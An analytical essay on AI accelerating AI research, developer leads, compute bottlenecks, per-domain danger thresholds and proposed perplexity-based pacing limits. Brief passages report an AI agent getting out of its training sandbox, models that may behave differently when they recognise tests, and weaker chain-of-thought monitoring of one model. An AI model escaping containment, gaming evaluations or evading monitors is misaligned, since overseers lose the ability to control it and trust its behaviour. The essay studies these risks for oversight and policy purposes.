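The best evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic let a small METR team study its internal data for 11 weeks between August and October 2026 and interview about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes the results. Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. METR tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

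The doubling is uncertain. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the team analyzed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when the team included models from other companies. Also, much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers.

Even so, the result was higher than some close observers had predicted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, which requires AI to roughly double the pace of progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads METR's findings as showing that Anthropic had already met it.

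Cotra also calculates how much faster the researchers themselves must be working. A model's capability depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. If the two normally contribute equally to growth, and growth in compute stays the same, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for total growth to double. If compute normally contributes less, the figure is closer to two.

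Better algorithms require both researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two are about equally important:

research speed = √(labor × experiment compute)

With the same amount of compute, improving algorithms two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labor. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises the requirement to perhaps ten times as much. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about 12 times, but people often misjudge how much time a tool saves them.

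A tenfold speedup is hard to reach while people still do part of the work. If AI does 80% of the work ten times faster and people do the rest at the old speed, the overall speedup is

1 / (0.2 + 0.8/10) = 3.6

If AI did its share of the work a hundred times faster, the overall speedup would rise only to 4.8 times, and it could never exceed 5 however fast AI became. If AI instead took over half of the work people still do, and did its share only ten times faster, the overall speedup would reach 5.3 times. To speed up a fixed set of tasks tenfold, AI would have to take over more than 90% of the work. A developer that is already good at automating code would therefore gain more from improving at the tasks people still do than from writing code even faster.

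In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* reported that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. People still set research priorities and decided which results to pursue and whether to scale up a system.

OpenAI published success rates two months later in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents completed without human help 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Capabilities were uneven even within AI research, with agents succeeding at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the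 code that runs a finished model for its users.

Progress looks faster on METR's own tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the length of tasks models can complete in half of their attempts was doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had reached 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that real research is much messier. Naam looked at the length of task that models complete 80% of the time inside OpenAI and Google. The length predicted from METR's data was 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. Some real assignments may be impossible for anyone, which would make the models look worse than they are. The comparison also uses almost no data from Anthropic, the company where METR found the acceleration.

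Models are even weaker at judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its employees found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But Opus 5.5 and other new models were "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar".

Two other tests support the same conclusion. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models the research literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what scientists published in 2026. The models matched the scientists' broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. Anthropic tested whether models can pick the better of two AI safety proposals. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and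 an estimated 77% for another human researcher.

The first premise is therefore true, but nobody outside the companies knows how large the effect is. A doubling on well-defined tasks is plausible, though it wouldn't show that a company is getting twice as good at deciding what to work on.

### Who leads at AI research?

The most direct comparison of developers is *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a set of eight open-ended research problems. It tests *experimental taste*, the ability to design useful experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. The model being tested describes an experiment, a separate coding agent writes all the code and runs it on a single GPU, and the model reads the report and chooses the next experiment. Each attempt gets 40 hours of GPU time.

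Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts and used the best human attempt at each problem as the baseline. A model's main score is the computing time the expert needed to reach a given result, divided by the computing time the model needed. If the expert took 20 GPU hours and the model took 10, the model scores 2. A second score compares the quality of the final results, regardless of how much computing time they took.

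| Researcher | Developer | Efficiency | 95% interval | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 2.30 | 1.15–4.37 | 1.14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 1.72 | 0.75–3.70 | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 1.60 | 0.77–3.02 | 1.13 |
| Best human expert | – | 1.00 | – | 1.00 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | 0.59 | 0.33–1.49 | 0.89 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 0.59 | 0.31–1.09 | 0.92 |
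| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 0.45 | 0.31–0.71 | 0.89 |

Anthropic has the best score, but its lead over OpenAI is small and uncertain. The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. At that rate, the difference between Opus 5.5 and Astra is about seven weeks of progress. Their final results are almost identical. The overlapping intervals don't prove that the two are equal, because most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of problems, which affects all the models together. Jaffe and Sherburn have more confidence in the trend than in any one model's score.

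Google could be anywhere in this ranking, because TasteVal included none of its models. The test also predates Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Astra had a clear lead over Opus 5.5 on the self-improvement tasks in GDPx, which favors OpenAI instead. The public evidence is enough to say that Anthropic and OpenAI are both strong at AI research, but not which one is ahead.

TasteVal's limits also matter for the compounding argument. Its test problems come with a fast, reliable score, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four problems, the efficiency of the two Claude models they tried fell by about half or slightly more, although four problems are too few for a firm result. They also had a model classify 540 submissions by originality. Most of the better ones combined known methods, some modified a method, and none contained a component new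 to the literature.

The final results have improved much more slowly than efficiency, doubling about every 14.6 months. Newer models mostly reach a good answer sooner and with less computing power. That is valuable in a race, but it does not give a developer answers that no rival could find.

Internal data would answer the question better. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how much of their AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee it, and how they divide their computing power. Outsiders could use these figures to compare developers if every company calculated them the same way. METR's study covered only Anthropic, and OpenAI's success rates come from its own employees' work, so these results can't be used to rank the two companies.

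### Computing power as the bottleneck

Faster researchers help less if they spend their time waiting for chips. Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, writing for the research organization Forethought in 2025, asked whether AI could keep accelerating its own progress through better software alone, with no new hardware. Their answer depends on a number, r, which is how many times software efficiency doubles each time total research effort doubles. If AI does all the research, and more efficient software means proportionally more AI researchers, then each doubling of efficiency takes

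2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. If r is 2, each doubling takes 71% as long as the last, and progress speeds up without any obvious limit until r changes. If r is 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and progress slows down. The dividing line is r = 1.

That calculation leaves out experiments. Under Cotra's formula, ten times as much labor with the same experiment compute makes research only 3.2 times as fast. If labor and compute can't replace each other at all, the extra labor adds nothing once every chip is busy. In 2025, the economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to find out which is closer to the truth, using a decade of data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. In one version of their model, labor and compute could easily replace each other, but in another they couldn't.

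Better experimental taste partly gets around the bottleneck because it gets more out of the same chips. Jaffe and Sherburn illustrate this with a model by Tom Cunningham and colleagues. In that model, progress becomes self-sustaining if each extra point on the ECI raises effective research effort by at least 0.154 in logarithmic terms, or about 17%. Reported productivity gains give only about 0.09. Improving taste adds up to 0.151 more per point, depending on the share of research spending that goes to experiments. With both effects, progress sustains itself under most of the model's plausible settings.

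But this holds only if AI directs every experiment and the company spends no research money on people. If a third of the spending still goes to human researchers, progress sustains itself under only about half of the plausible settings, and under none once experiments take more than about 30% of the budget. The need for human work and the scarcity of chips can together prevent self-sustaining progress, even if neither would alone.

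A second illustration uses the AI Futures Model, which forecasts when AI will far exceed people at everything. When TasteVal's trend replaces the modelers' own assumption, the chance that improvements in taste alone would make progress accelerate without limit rises from 51% to 88%. Jaffe and Sherburn call both exercises "naive extrapolations, not forecasts". Both rely on the assumption that a trend from single-GPU problems also holds for research on very large clusters.

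METR found no obvious bottleneck at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is important evidence, but outsiders can't check it because Anthropic redacted the underlying analysis.

If chips turn out to be the limit, the most powerful lead may be in chips rather than in any domain of AI capability, and capability profiles don't show who has the most chips. Under Cotra's formula, a company with twice as much experiment compute does research 41% faster than an equally skilled rival.

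### Can a developer keep the gain to itself?

Selling access to a model gives rivals some of its value. Anyone can pay to use Opus 5.5, including researchers who compete with Anthropic, although a company can restrict such use in its terms. Only the developer benefits from its unreleased models, its secret methods and its freedom to use models more heavily than outsiders can afford.

Unreleased models seem to matter a great deal. Mowshowitz points out that, judging by public models alone, progress may have jumped once and otherwise continued at its old pace. The acceleration is clear only when Anthropic's internal models are included. A rival who can buy only the public models therefore has weaker tools.

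Anthropic also treats its methods as worth protecting. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." This explanation makes sense only if the company believes it has useful knowledge that its rivals lack and could copy.

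*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some OpenAI researchers' coding agents cost as much as $23,000 a day in computing power. Spending more on computing power may also make the research more efficient. On six of TasteVal's problems, making Claude Opus 5 think for longer between experiments raised its efficiency by an estimated 38%, though the result is also consistent with no improvement. A 38% gain would be worth about six weeks of progress and would cost 53% more. A rich developer could therefore use extra computing power to make up part of another developer's lead or to extend its own.

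Copying has still kept followers fairly close. Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 is as efficient on TasteVal as GPT-5.6 Sol, which was OpenAI's flagship until September. If efficiency doubles every three months, GLM-5.3 is about six months behind Opus 5.5. Followers also learn from researchers who change jobs, from papers that other companies publish, and from new products, which show that something is possible even if they don't show how.

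The second premise is probably the weakest of the four over several years, but much stronger over a few months. How long a secret has to last depends on how fast research moves. If research runs at ten times its old speed, a secret that lasts six months protects what would once have been five years of work.

A leader could also choose not to exploit its lead. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the industry to slow down, as Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, given how uncertain they are about alignment. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits that a company would cross only after reaching certain safety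 milestones. If the leader reached such a limit first and stopped, its rivals would catch up while it waited. But METR's data show that Anthropic's progress sped up in the months around Amodei's appeal.

### Does a research lead spread to other domains?

A developer that is good at AI research can choose where to improve. Anthropic's jump in mathematics in the first half of 2026 shows how quickly a strong company can remove a weakness. There is no evidence that automated research caused that jump, but faster research should make such jumps easier.

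Training should work best where a computer can check the answer, because developers can then use reinforcement learning on a huge number of practice problems. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a clear acceleration in several measures of AI progress, but cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. Answers in hacking, mathematics and software are easy to check, but a strategic plan may take years to succeed or fail, and experiments that measure whether people have changed their minds are slow. Training also transfers unevenly between domains, so a breakthrough in one kind of reasoning may do little for another.

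A company with the best AI researchers in the world would still have to build factories, run drug trials and persuade customers to change how they work, all of which takes time. Of Bostrom's other five abilities, hacking would probably follow a research lead first, because it needs only software and computing power. Economic productivity and technology research would follow more slowly.

AI research automation is still the strongest candidate for the most important domain, because it is the only lead on the list that can help produce all the others. The case depends on how fast progress becomes. At the current pace, a small lead in research gives a developer roughly a few months' advantage in everything else, and rivals have repeatedly closed gaps of that size. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the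 catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but finds it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

### Do divided leads keep power divided?

If OpenAI leads in mathematics, Anthropic in agentic work and Google in factual reliability, then no developer dominates, and customers and governments can turn to a competitor. This offers some protection against any one developer becoming too powerful, but doesn't guarantee it.

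Customers can also combine models. Take the three invented models from the example about weighting, where A led in coding, B in mathematics and C in multimodal work. A customer who uses the best model for each kind of work gets an average of 89.3 points, compared with 78.0 from C alone, the best single choice. If one of the developers cuts this customer off, the average falls only a little:

| Developer that withdraws | Average from the remaining two | Loss |
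|---|---|---|
| A | 86.0 | 3.3 |
| B | 84.7 | 4.7 |
| C | 83.3 | 6.0 |

A developer's power over its customers depends on its lead over the next best option, not on its absolute capability. A scores highest in coding but has the least power to threaten anyone, because B is a decent substitute. Customers lose this protection if switching is expensive, for example because a company has built all its software around one developer's agents.

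The overall lead has also passed from one company to another every few months. A company that expects to lose its lead so soon has little time to exploit it, and its customers have good reason not to depend on that company.

However, all of this happened while people still did much of the research. If a leader's research became fast enough, rivals might never overtake it. A lead in AI research would then be enough, because the leader could use it to catch up quickly in domains where it was behind, such as mathematics or video. Having different developers lead in those domains would therefore offer little protection.

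Power can also depend on reaching a certain level of ability, regardless of who is ahead. Suppose that any model with a Cyber ECI above 165 could disable a hospital's computers. Astra and Opus 5.5 both scored 171, so both developers would have that ability. Several companies can balance one another in this way while all of them gain power over everyone else, and the hospital would be no safer with three potential attackers than with one.

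The leading companies aren't fully independent of one another either. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all American, and a US government directive made Anthropic suspend access to Fable 5. A government that could direct all three would have the best model in nearly every domain, however evenly the companies divide the leads.

Finally, the division is visible only among released models. A developer's unreleased system might lead in every domain, and outsiders have no study of OpenAI or Google comparable to METR's study of Anthropic.

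## Which domain leads matter most for preventing harm?

A developer's power depends mainly on how far ahead it is, but the danger of misuse depends on how capable the best model within an attacker's reach is. If an open-weight model can already do what the attacker needs, the existence of several better closed models doesn't protect the victims.

### The gap and the level

The gap between models and their level of capability can change independently. Suppose an attack needs a score of 152 in some domain. In January, the leader scores 150 and the best open-weight model 140, and both gain seven points every six months. The leader passes 152 in July, and the open-weight model passes it the following January, with 154. The leader is still 10 points ahead, but anyone with enough hardware can now carry out the attack.

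AISI treats the gap between closed and open-weight models in cybersecurity as advance notice. When closed models reach a new level of cyber capability, the usual lag gives a rough date for when people will have the same capability without safeguards. Once an open-weight model is released, users can remove its safeguards and its developer can't recall it.

A model can be far behind and still be dangerous, because attackers can try more than once. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had an overall cyber score of 32.2% in the joint UK and US tests in July, while the top US models averaged 76.2%. K3 still completed one of its ten simulated network attacks. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, 22 attempts give K3 a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. The best closed models, which succeeded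 six or seven times in ten, need two or three attempts to reach the same chance. On these assumptions, K3's disadvantage is mostly that attackers must pay for more attempts. Repeated attempts are harder on real networks, where failures can alert the defenders. The 10% figure is also uncertain, since one success in ten is consistent with a true rate of under 1% or over 40%.

The number of developers above a dangerous capability level also matters. Several developers with equal abilities can keep one another's power in check, but they also give thieves more targets. If each developer has a 5% chance per year of having its model's weights stolen, the chance of at least one theft in a year is 14% with three developers and 40% with ten.

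Some harm can happen without an attacker. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that an AI agent got out of its training sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it, and that OpenAI then suspended training and tests of its strongest models in September. The risk of accidents like this depends on how capable a company's best model is, whether or not the public can use it.

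### A threshold for each domain

Developers' safety frameworks list dangerous capabilities in advance and the protections each would require. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of helping people with basic technical backgrounds create and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

OpenAI's framework has two levels, High and Critical, in each of three domains. This is a shortened version of the definitions OpenAI published in April 2025:

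| Domain | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat | Lets experts create a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the process without people |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale operations, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help |
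| AI self-improvement | Helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a strong mid-career engineer would | Fully automates AI research, or makes a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

None of these definitions refers to an overall score. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) still assesses the three domains separately.

GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI rated Critical in cybersecurity, after rating earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High. A Critical rating requires safeguards during development as well as before release. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that in expert-led tests Astra found unknown flaws in a browser and in the core of an operating system, and built working exploits for them. Finding one such flaw in a well-maintained browser can take a skilled researcher weeks,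 and building a complete attack from it takes about as long again, according to *Path to Astra* (2026), a post on the Korean PyTorch forum about OpenAI's announcement.

An overall score would have given little sign of this change. In September, Astra was four points above Sol on the general ECI, or three to four months of progress at the usual pace. The rating also doesn't depend on whether Astra leads, because neither model became less dangerous when Claude Opus 5.5 later matched Astra on the Cyber ECI.

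Other companies also divide risk by domain. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework has separate levels for weapons, cyberattacks, AI research and harmful manipulation. Anthropic organizes its August 2026 risk report by type of risk, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic's report also covers an unreleased system, "Model 2", which scored 62.8% on a test of substituting for the company's own researchers, compared with 54.8% for Claude Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Claude Mythos 5. Mythos 5 scored lower than Mythos Preview even though it came out later, so a newer model isn't always closer to a given threshold.

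Separate thresholds make sense because strength in one dangerous domain is enough to cause harm, and weakness elsewhere doesn't cancel it. Take two invented models and a danger threshold of 80 in each domain:

| | Cybersecurity | Biology | AI research | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Y | 45 | 90 | 45 | 60 | 90 |

A limit of 65 on the average score would stop X, which crosses no threshold, and allow Y, which crosses one. A buyer who needs every skill at once has reason to look at a model's lowest score, but the highest score is more informative about misuse.

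A developer's position relative to its rivals can still affect the frameworks indirectly. In 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The rationale is that a second dangerous model adds little risk once attackers have the first. But if every company reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them. A second model may also add more risk than this argument assumes, because it may be cheaper, more reliable or better at some part of the task.

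Outsiders have limited means of checking whether a company has crossed its own thresholds. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic relied heavily on non-public evidence, including internal tests and monitoring, in its February 2026 assessment of automated research.

### When a cyber lead helps defenders

A lead in cybersecurity can prevent harm directly, because defenders can use the same skill as attackers to find security flaws, and then fix them. If defenders get a new model first, they can fix some of these flaws before attackers have anything as good.

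OpenAI has tried to use its models this way. It restricted the released version of Astra to defensive uses and planned to open the more advanced functions in stages through Daybreak, its program for defenders, according to ITmedia NEWS's *OpenAI、「GPT-6 Astra」を一部組織向けに公開 サイバー能力が初の「Critical」に* (2026). OpenAI's announcement *GPT‑6 Cyber*, published on 5 November, describes a specialized model trained to find exploitable flaws, confirm them and develop fixes while staying within the scope researchers set.

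Defenders need a lead long enough to find software flaws, fix them and get the fixes to users. Suppose attackers get an equally good model six months after defenders, roughly the lag that testers have measured for open-weight models. If writing a fix takes one month and getting it onto users' machines takes two, only flaws found in the first three months will be fixed in time. Defenders can use nearly the whole six months if they are protecting a browser that updates itself within days. The lead delays attacks on a hospital scanner that nobody updates for years, but it doesn't prevent them.

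Attackers can also study a published fix to find the flaw it repairs. In Epoch AI's Firefox test, an open-weight model could do this before users had the update. Finding flaws faster without installing fixes faster could therefore leave users less safe for a while.

Partial repair may also protect less than it seems to. Suppose a program has 100 flaws that a new model could find, an attacker has a 10% chance of finding any particular one, and one is enough:

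| Flaws repaired | Flaws left | Chance that the attacker finds at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | Over 99.9% |
| 80 | 20 | 88% |
| 95 | 5 | 41% |
| 99 | 1 | 10% |

The first 80 repairs achieve little here compared with the next 19. Well-maintained software is often better off, because attackers usually have to combine several flaws, and repairing any one of them can stop the attack.

Defenders had a short head start in 2026. In the spring, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps AISI had seen on long simulated attacks. By early November, anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched June's Claude Mythos 5 on AISI's new networks. Defenders with access to Mythos 5 therefore had about five months before similar skills were available to anyone.

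A follower can choose to lengthen that period. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot cut hacking data before it released the model's weights. Few other developers have tried to fall further behind in one domain while catching up in the rest. This choice makes sense if the company sells coding and office work, since its customers lose little.

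A lead in cyber capabilities prevents the most harm when the company holding it gives maintainers of widely used software access to those capabilities, and when the maintainers can install fixes quickly. Which company holds the lead matters much less.

### Biology

A lead in biology helps defenders less than a lead in cybersecurity. A software company can send out a fix in days, but a new vaccine takes months to develop at best, and then people have to manufacture and distribute it. Better models can still help with detection and treatment. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) proposed working with several governments to counter AI-assisted bioterrorism, including by using AI to detect and prevent it.

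The most direct test of danger measures *uplift*, the extra help a model gives. The Frontier Model Forum describes an experiment in which novices simulate the main steps of an attack, some with access to a model and some without. Uplift is the difference between the two groups' success rates.

Anthropic ran a related trial for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, in which participants wrote plans and experts graded them. People with only the internet scored 25% on average, and people with the model scored 63%, about 2.5 times as high. Each score had a margin of about 13 points. The model is now long out of date, and a good written plan is not enough to produce a working weapon, since laboratory work requires practical skills that are hard to learn from text.

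A model's measured uplift depends on the baseline it is compared with. Suppose novices succeed at a simulated task 10% of the time without AI, 30% with last year's open-weight model and 35% with a new one. The new model's uplift is 25 points compared with no AI, but only 5 points compared with what people can already download. If the baseline is updated every year, each new model could look harmless while the total danger keeps rising. OpenAI's framework avoids this by using a fixed baseline, the tools people had in 2021. The 5-point figure is still the right one for the narrower decision of whether to release the new model when the older one is already public.

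The leading developers reached similar warning levels within three months of each other in 2025. Anthropic put stronger protections on Claude Opus 4 in May because it couldn't rule out that the model would help people make biological weapons. OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as having High capability in biology in July, and Google reported in August that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached an early-warning level. These announcements are weak evidence about who was ahead, because each company wrote its own thresholds, ran its own tests and acted partly as a precaution.

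Knowledge tests aren't much better for judging danger. On a 2025 test of practical virology, OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to suit their own specialties. Once models outscore the experts, further differences between developers' scores are weak evidence of whether a novice could succeed, because the novice may still lack hands-on skill.

Newer rankings reflect both a model's ability and its willingness to help. If Google wins the biology tasks in GDPx because its filters are weaker, its lead is a safety concern even if its models are no more able than its rivals', since an attacker choosing between two equally able models would pick the one that refuses less. The GDPx tasks are legitimate work, though, so a model that helps with them may still refuse a dangerous request.

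### Leads in alignment, honesty and reliability

*Alignment* is the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Unlike a lead in capability, a lead in alignment research does the most good after rivals copy it. If one company knows how to make very capable models safe and another builds a very capable model without that knowledge, the first company's lead protects only its own users. Companies have a commercial reason to keep a capability secret, but publishing their safety methods is better for preventing harm.

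Alignment also protects against some harms better than others. It can stop a closed model from helping an attacker or from causing damage without being told to. It is much less effective in an open-weight model, because users can train the refusals away.

A more reliable model is less likely to delete a customer's files or give a doctor the wrong dose, but it is also more likely to complete an attack that takes many steps. If a model gets each of 32 steps right 95% of the time and can't recover from errors, it completes the sequence 19% of the time. At 99% per step, it completes the sequence 72% of the time. Google's lead in avoiding wrong guesses about facts reduces accidents, but it doesn't limit what a malicious user could do with the same model.

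OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests of good behavior, which cover whether the model obeys restrictions, whether it deceives users about its coding, how it behaves when its search tool is broken, and whether it reasons about the test instead of the task. The UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, an organization that studies deceptive AI, also ran evaluations.

Tests of whether a model behaves well are harder to interpret than capability tests. A model shows that it can build exploits by building one, but it could answer honestly in every test and still be dishonest later. If a model behaves well in all of 1,000 independent tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a model handling ten million tasks a day would fail 30,000 times a day. If the model recognizes that it is being tested, the true rate could be higher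 than 0.3%, because the tests no longer resemble ordinary use.

One way around this is to watch what models do in practice. Developers check a model's *chain of thought*, the written reasoning it produces before it acts, for signs of misbehavior. InfoQ reports that, according to the system card, this monitoring works substantially less well with Astra. Astra, OpenAI's first Critical cyber model, was therefore also harder to oversee, which no capability index would show.

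There is no good basis for naming a leader in alignment, because companies mostly test it on their own scenarios and outside tests of factual caution measure only a small part of honesty. Skill at alignment *research*, one of the domains in GDPx, is different from being aligned, since a model could design excellent safety experiments and still deceive its users.

### One number for limiting frontier AI

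In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a single yardstick for a related problem, how fast the frontier as a whole should move. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should use *perplexity* to compare models and to inform shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A *token* is a word or part of a word, and for a text of N tokens,

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ log(probability the model gave to the token that came next)

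During *pretraining*, the first stage of training, this quantity is usually called the loss, and lower is better. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 on OpenAI's test text, GPT-4 had about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began producing major results in mathematics. With natural logarithms, 0.99 means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.7 equally likely tokens, and 0.76 means 2.1.

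Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and cross each one only once they can understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. A week later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, backed the idea and called perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ".

The case for using a single number, such as loss, is partly practical. Companies can agree on it without deciding how to weigh a model's biology skills against its hacking skills, and they can measure it before turning the raw model into a product. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that loss has remained a useful measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

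Log-perplexity also shows changes in the pace of progress. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that OpenAI's fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at around 0.68 to 0.70. Getting there from 0.76 would take about three years at the old rate and five or six months at the new one, so a limit would have to come soon to have much effect. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is a measurement artifact, and OpenAI acknowledges that its test text is small. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) says an artifact is possible but doubts it.

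Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. It misses reinforcement learning, developers can shift the number by changing how they train or test, and a limit could push them toward more reinforcement learning, which may be riskier. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists some of the figures in the post, with capability scores from Anthropic's own version of the ECI:

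| Model | Pretraining loss (approximate) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher on capability. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses but capability scores of 130, 133 and 140. Mowshowitz points out that loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so a limit at GPT-4's level would have missed most of OpenAI's progress in that time.

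Even a perfect measure of overall prediction could miss a large gain in a dangerous domain. Suppose 1% of the test text concerns computer security and a new model cuts its loss on that text from 1.0 to 0.5, an enormous improvement. The average loss would fall by 0.005, about 12 days of progress at the 2026 rate. OpenAI's test text comes from its own code, so it probably contains very little biology, and a model could improve greatly at biology without changing the average. Mowshowitz also quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Models might therefore reach a loss limit of 0.70 long before they gain some dangerous ability, or just after.

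Lower perplexity doesn't always mean more correct answers. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that if a new model is more confident than an old one, its accuracy must also rise by enough, or the old model will have lower perplexity. Suppose one model answers yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time and always gives its answer a probability of 80%. Its average loss is 0.50. Another is right 85% of the time but always 99% confident, and this overconfidence raises its average loss to 0.70.

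Comparing companies is also difficult because their models divide text into tokens differently. If one model splits a passage into 1,000 tokens with an average loss of 0.9, its total loss is 900. A model that splits the passage into 900 tokens and predicts it equally well has the same total but an average of 1.0. Measuring loss per character would solve this problem, but the companies would still need to test on the same text. OpenAI and Anthropic each tested on their own code, so for now outsiders can compare how fast the two curves fall but not their heights.

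Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think an independent body could make a shared test fairly easily, but they worry more about cheating. For example, a model that could never produce the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text and still be extremely capable. Auditors would spot that trick, but subtler ones might be hard to distinguish from honest changes in training. Companies could also keep discovering better training methods while staying within the limit, so progress could jump if the limit were later loosened or one company broke it.

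Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal as one part of a wider set of limits. They argue that the problem of reinforcement learning makes the proposal incomplete but not harmful, and that companies could add further limits once a first standard existed. Kaplan wants several measures from the start, covering overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. The disagreement is narrower than it seems, because Pachocki also wrote of "other measurements" and acknowledged that perplexity misses advances outside pretraining.

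A limit on perplexity could slow general progress and give people more time to learn how to oversee AI, but preventing misuse requires thresholds for each domain, since a model can be ordinary overall but dangerous in one domain. A rule that stops development when a model crosses *any* agreed threshold could combine both kinds of limit. It would not require weights, as a composite index would, but companies would still have to agree on where to set each threshold. Altman and Brockman have not proposed a first limit, and Constantin notes that they also do not say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.
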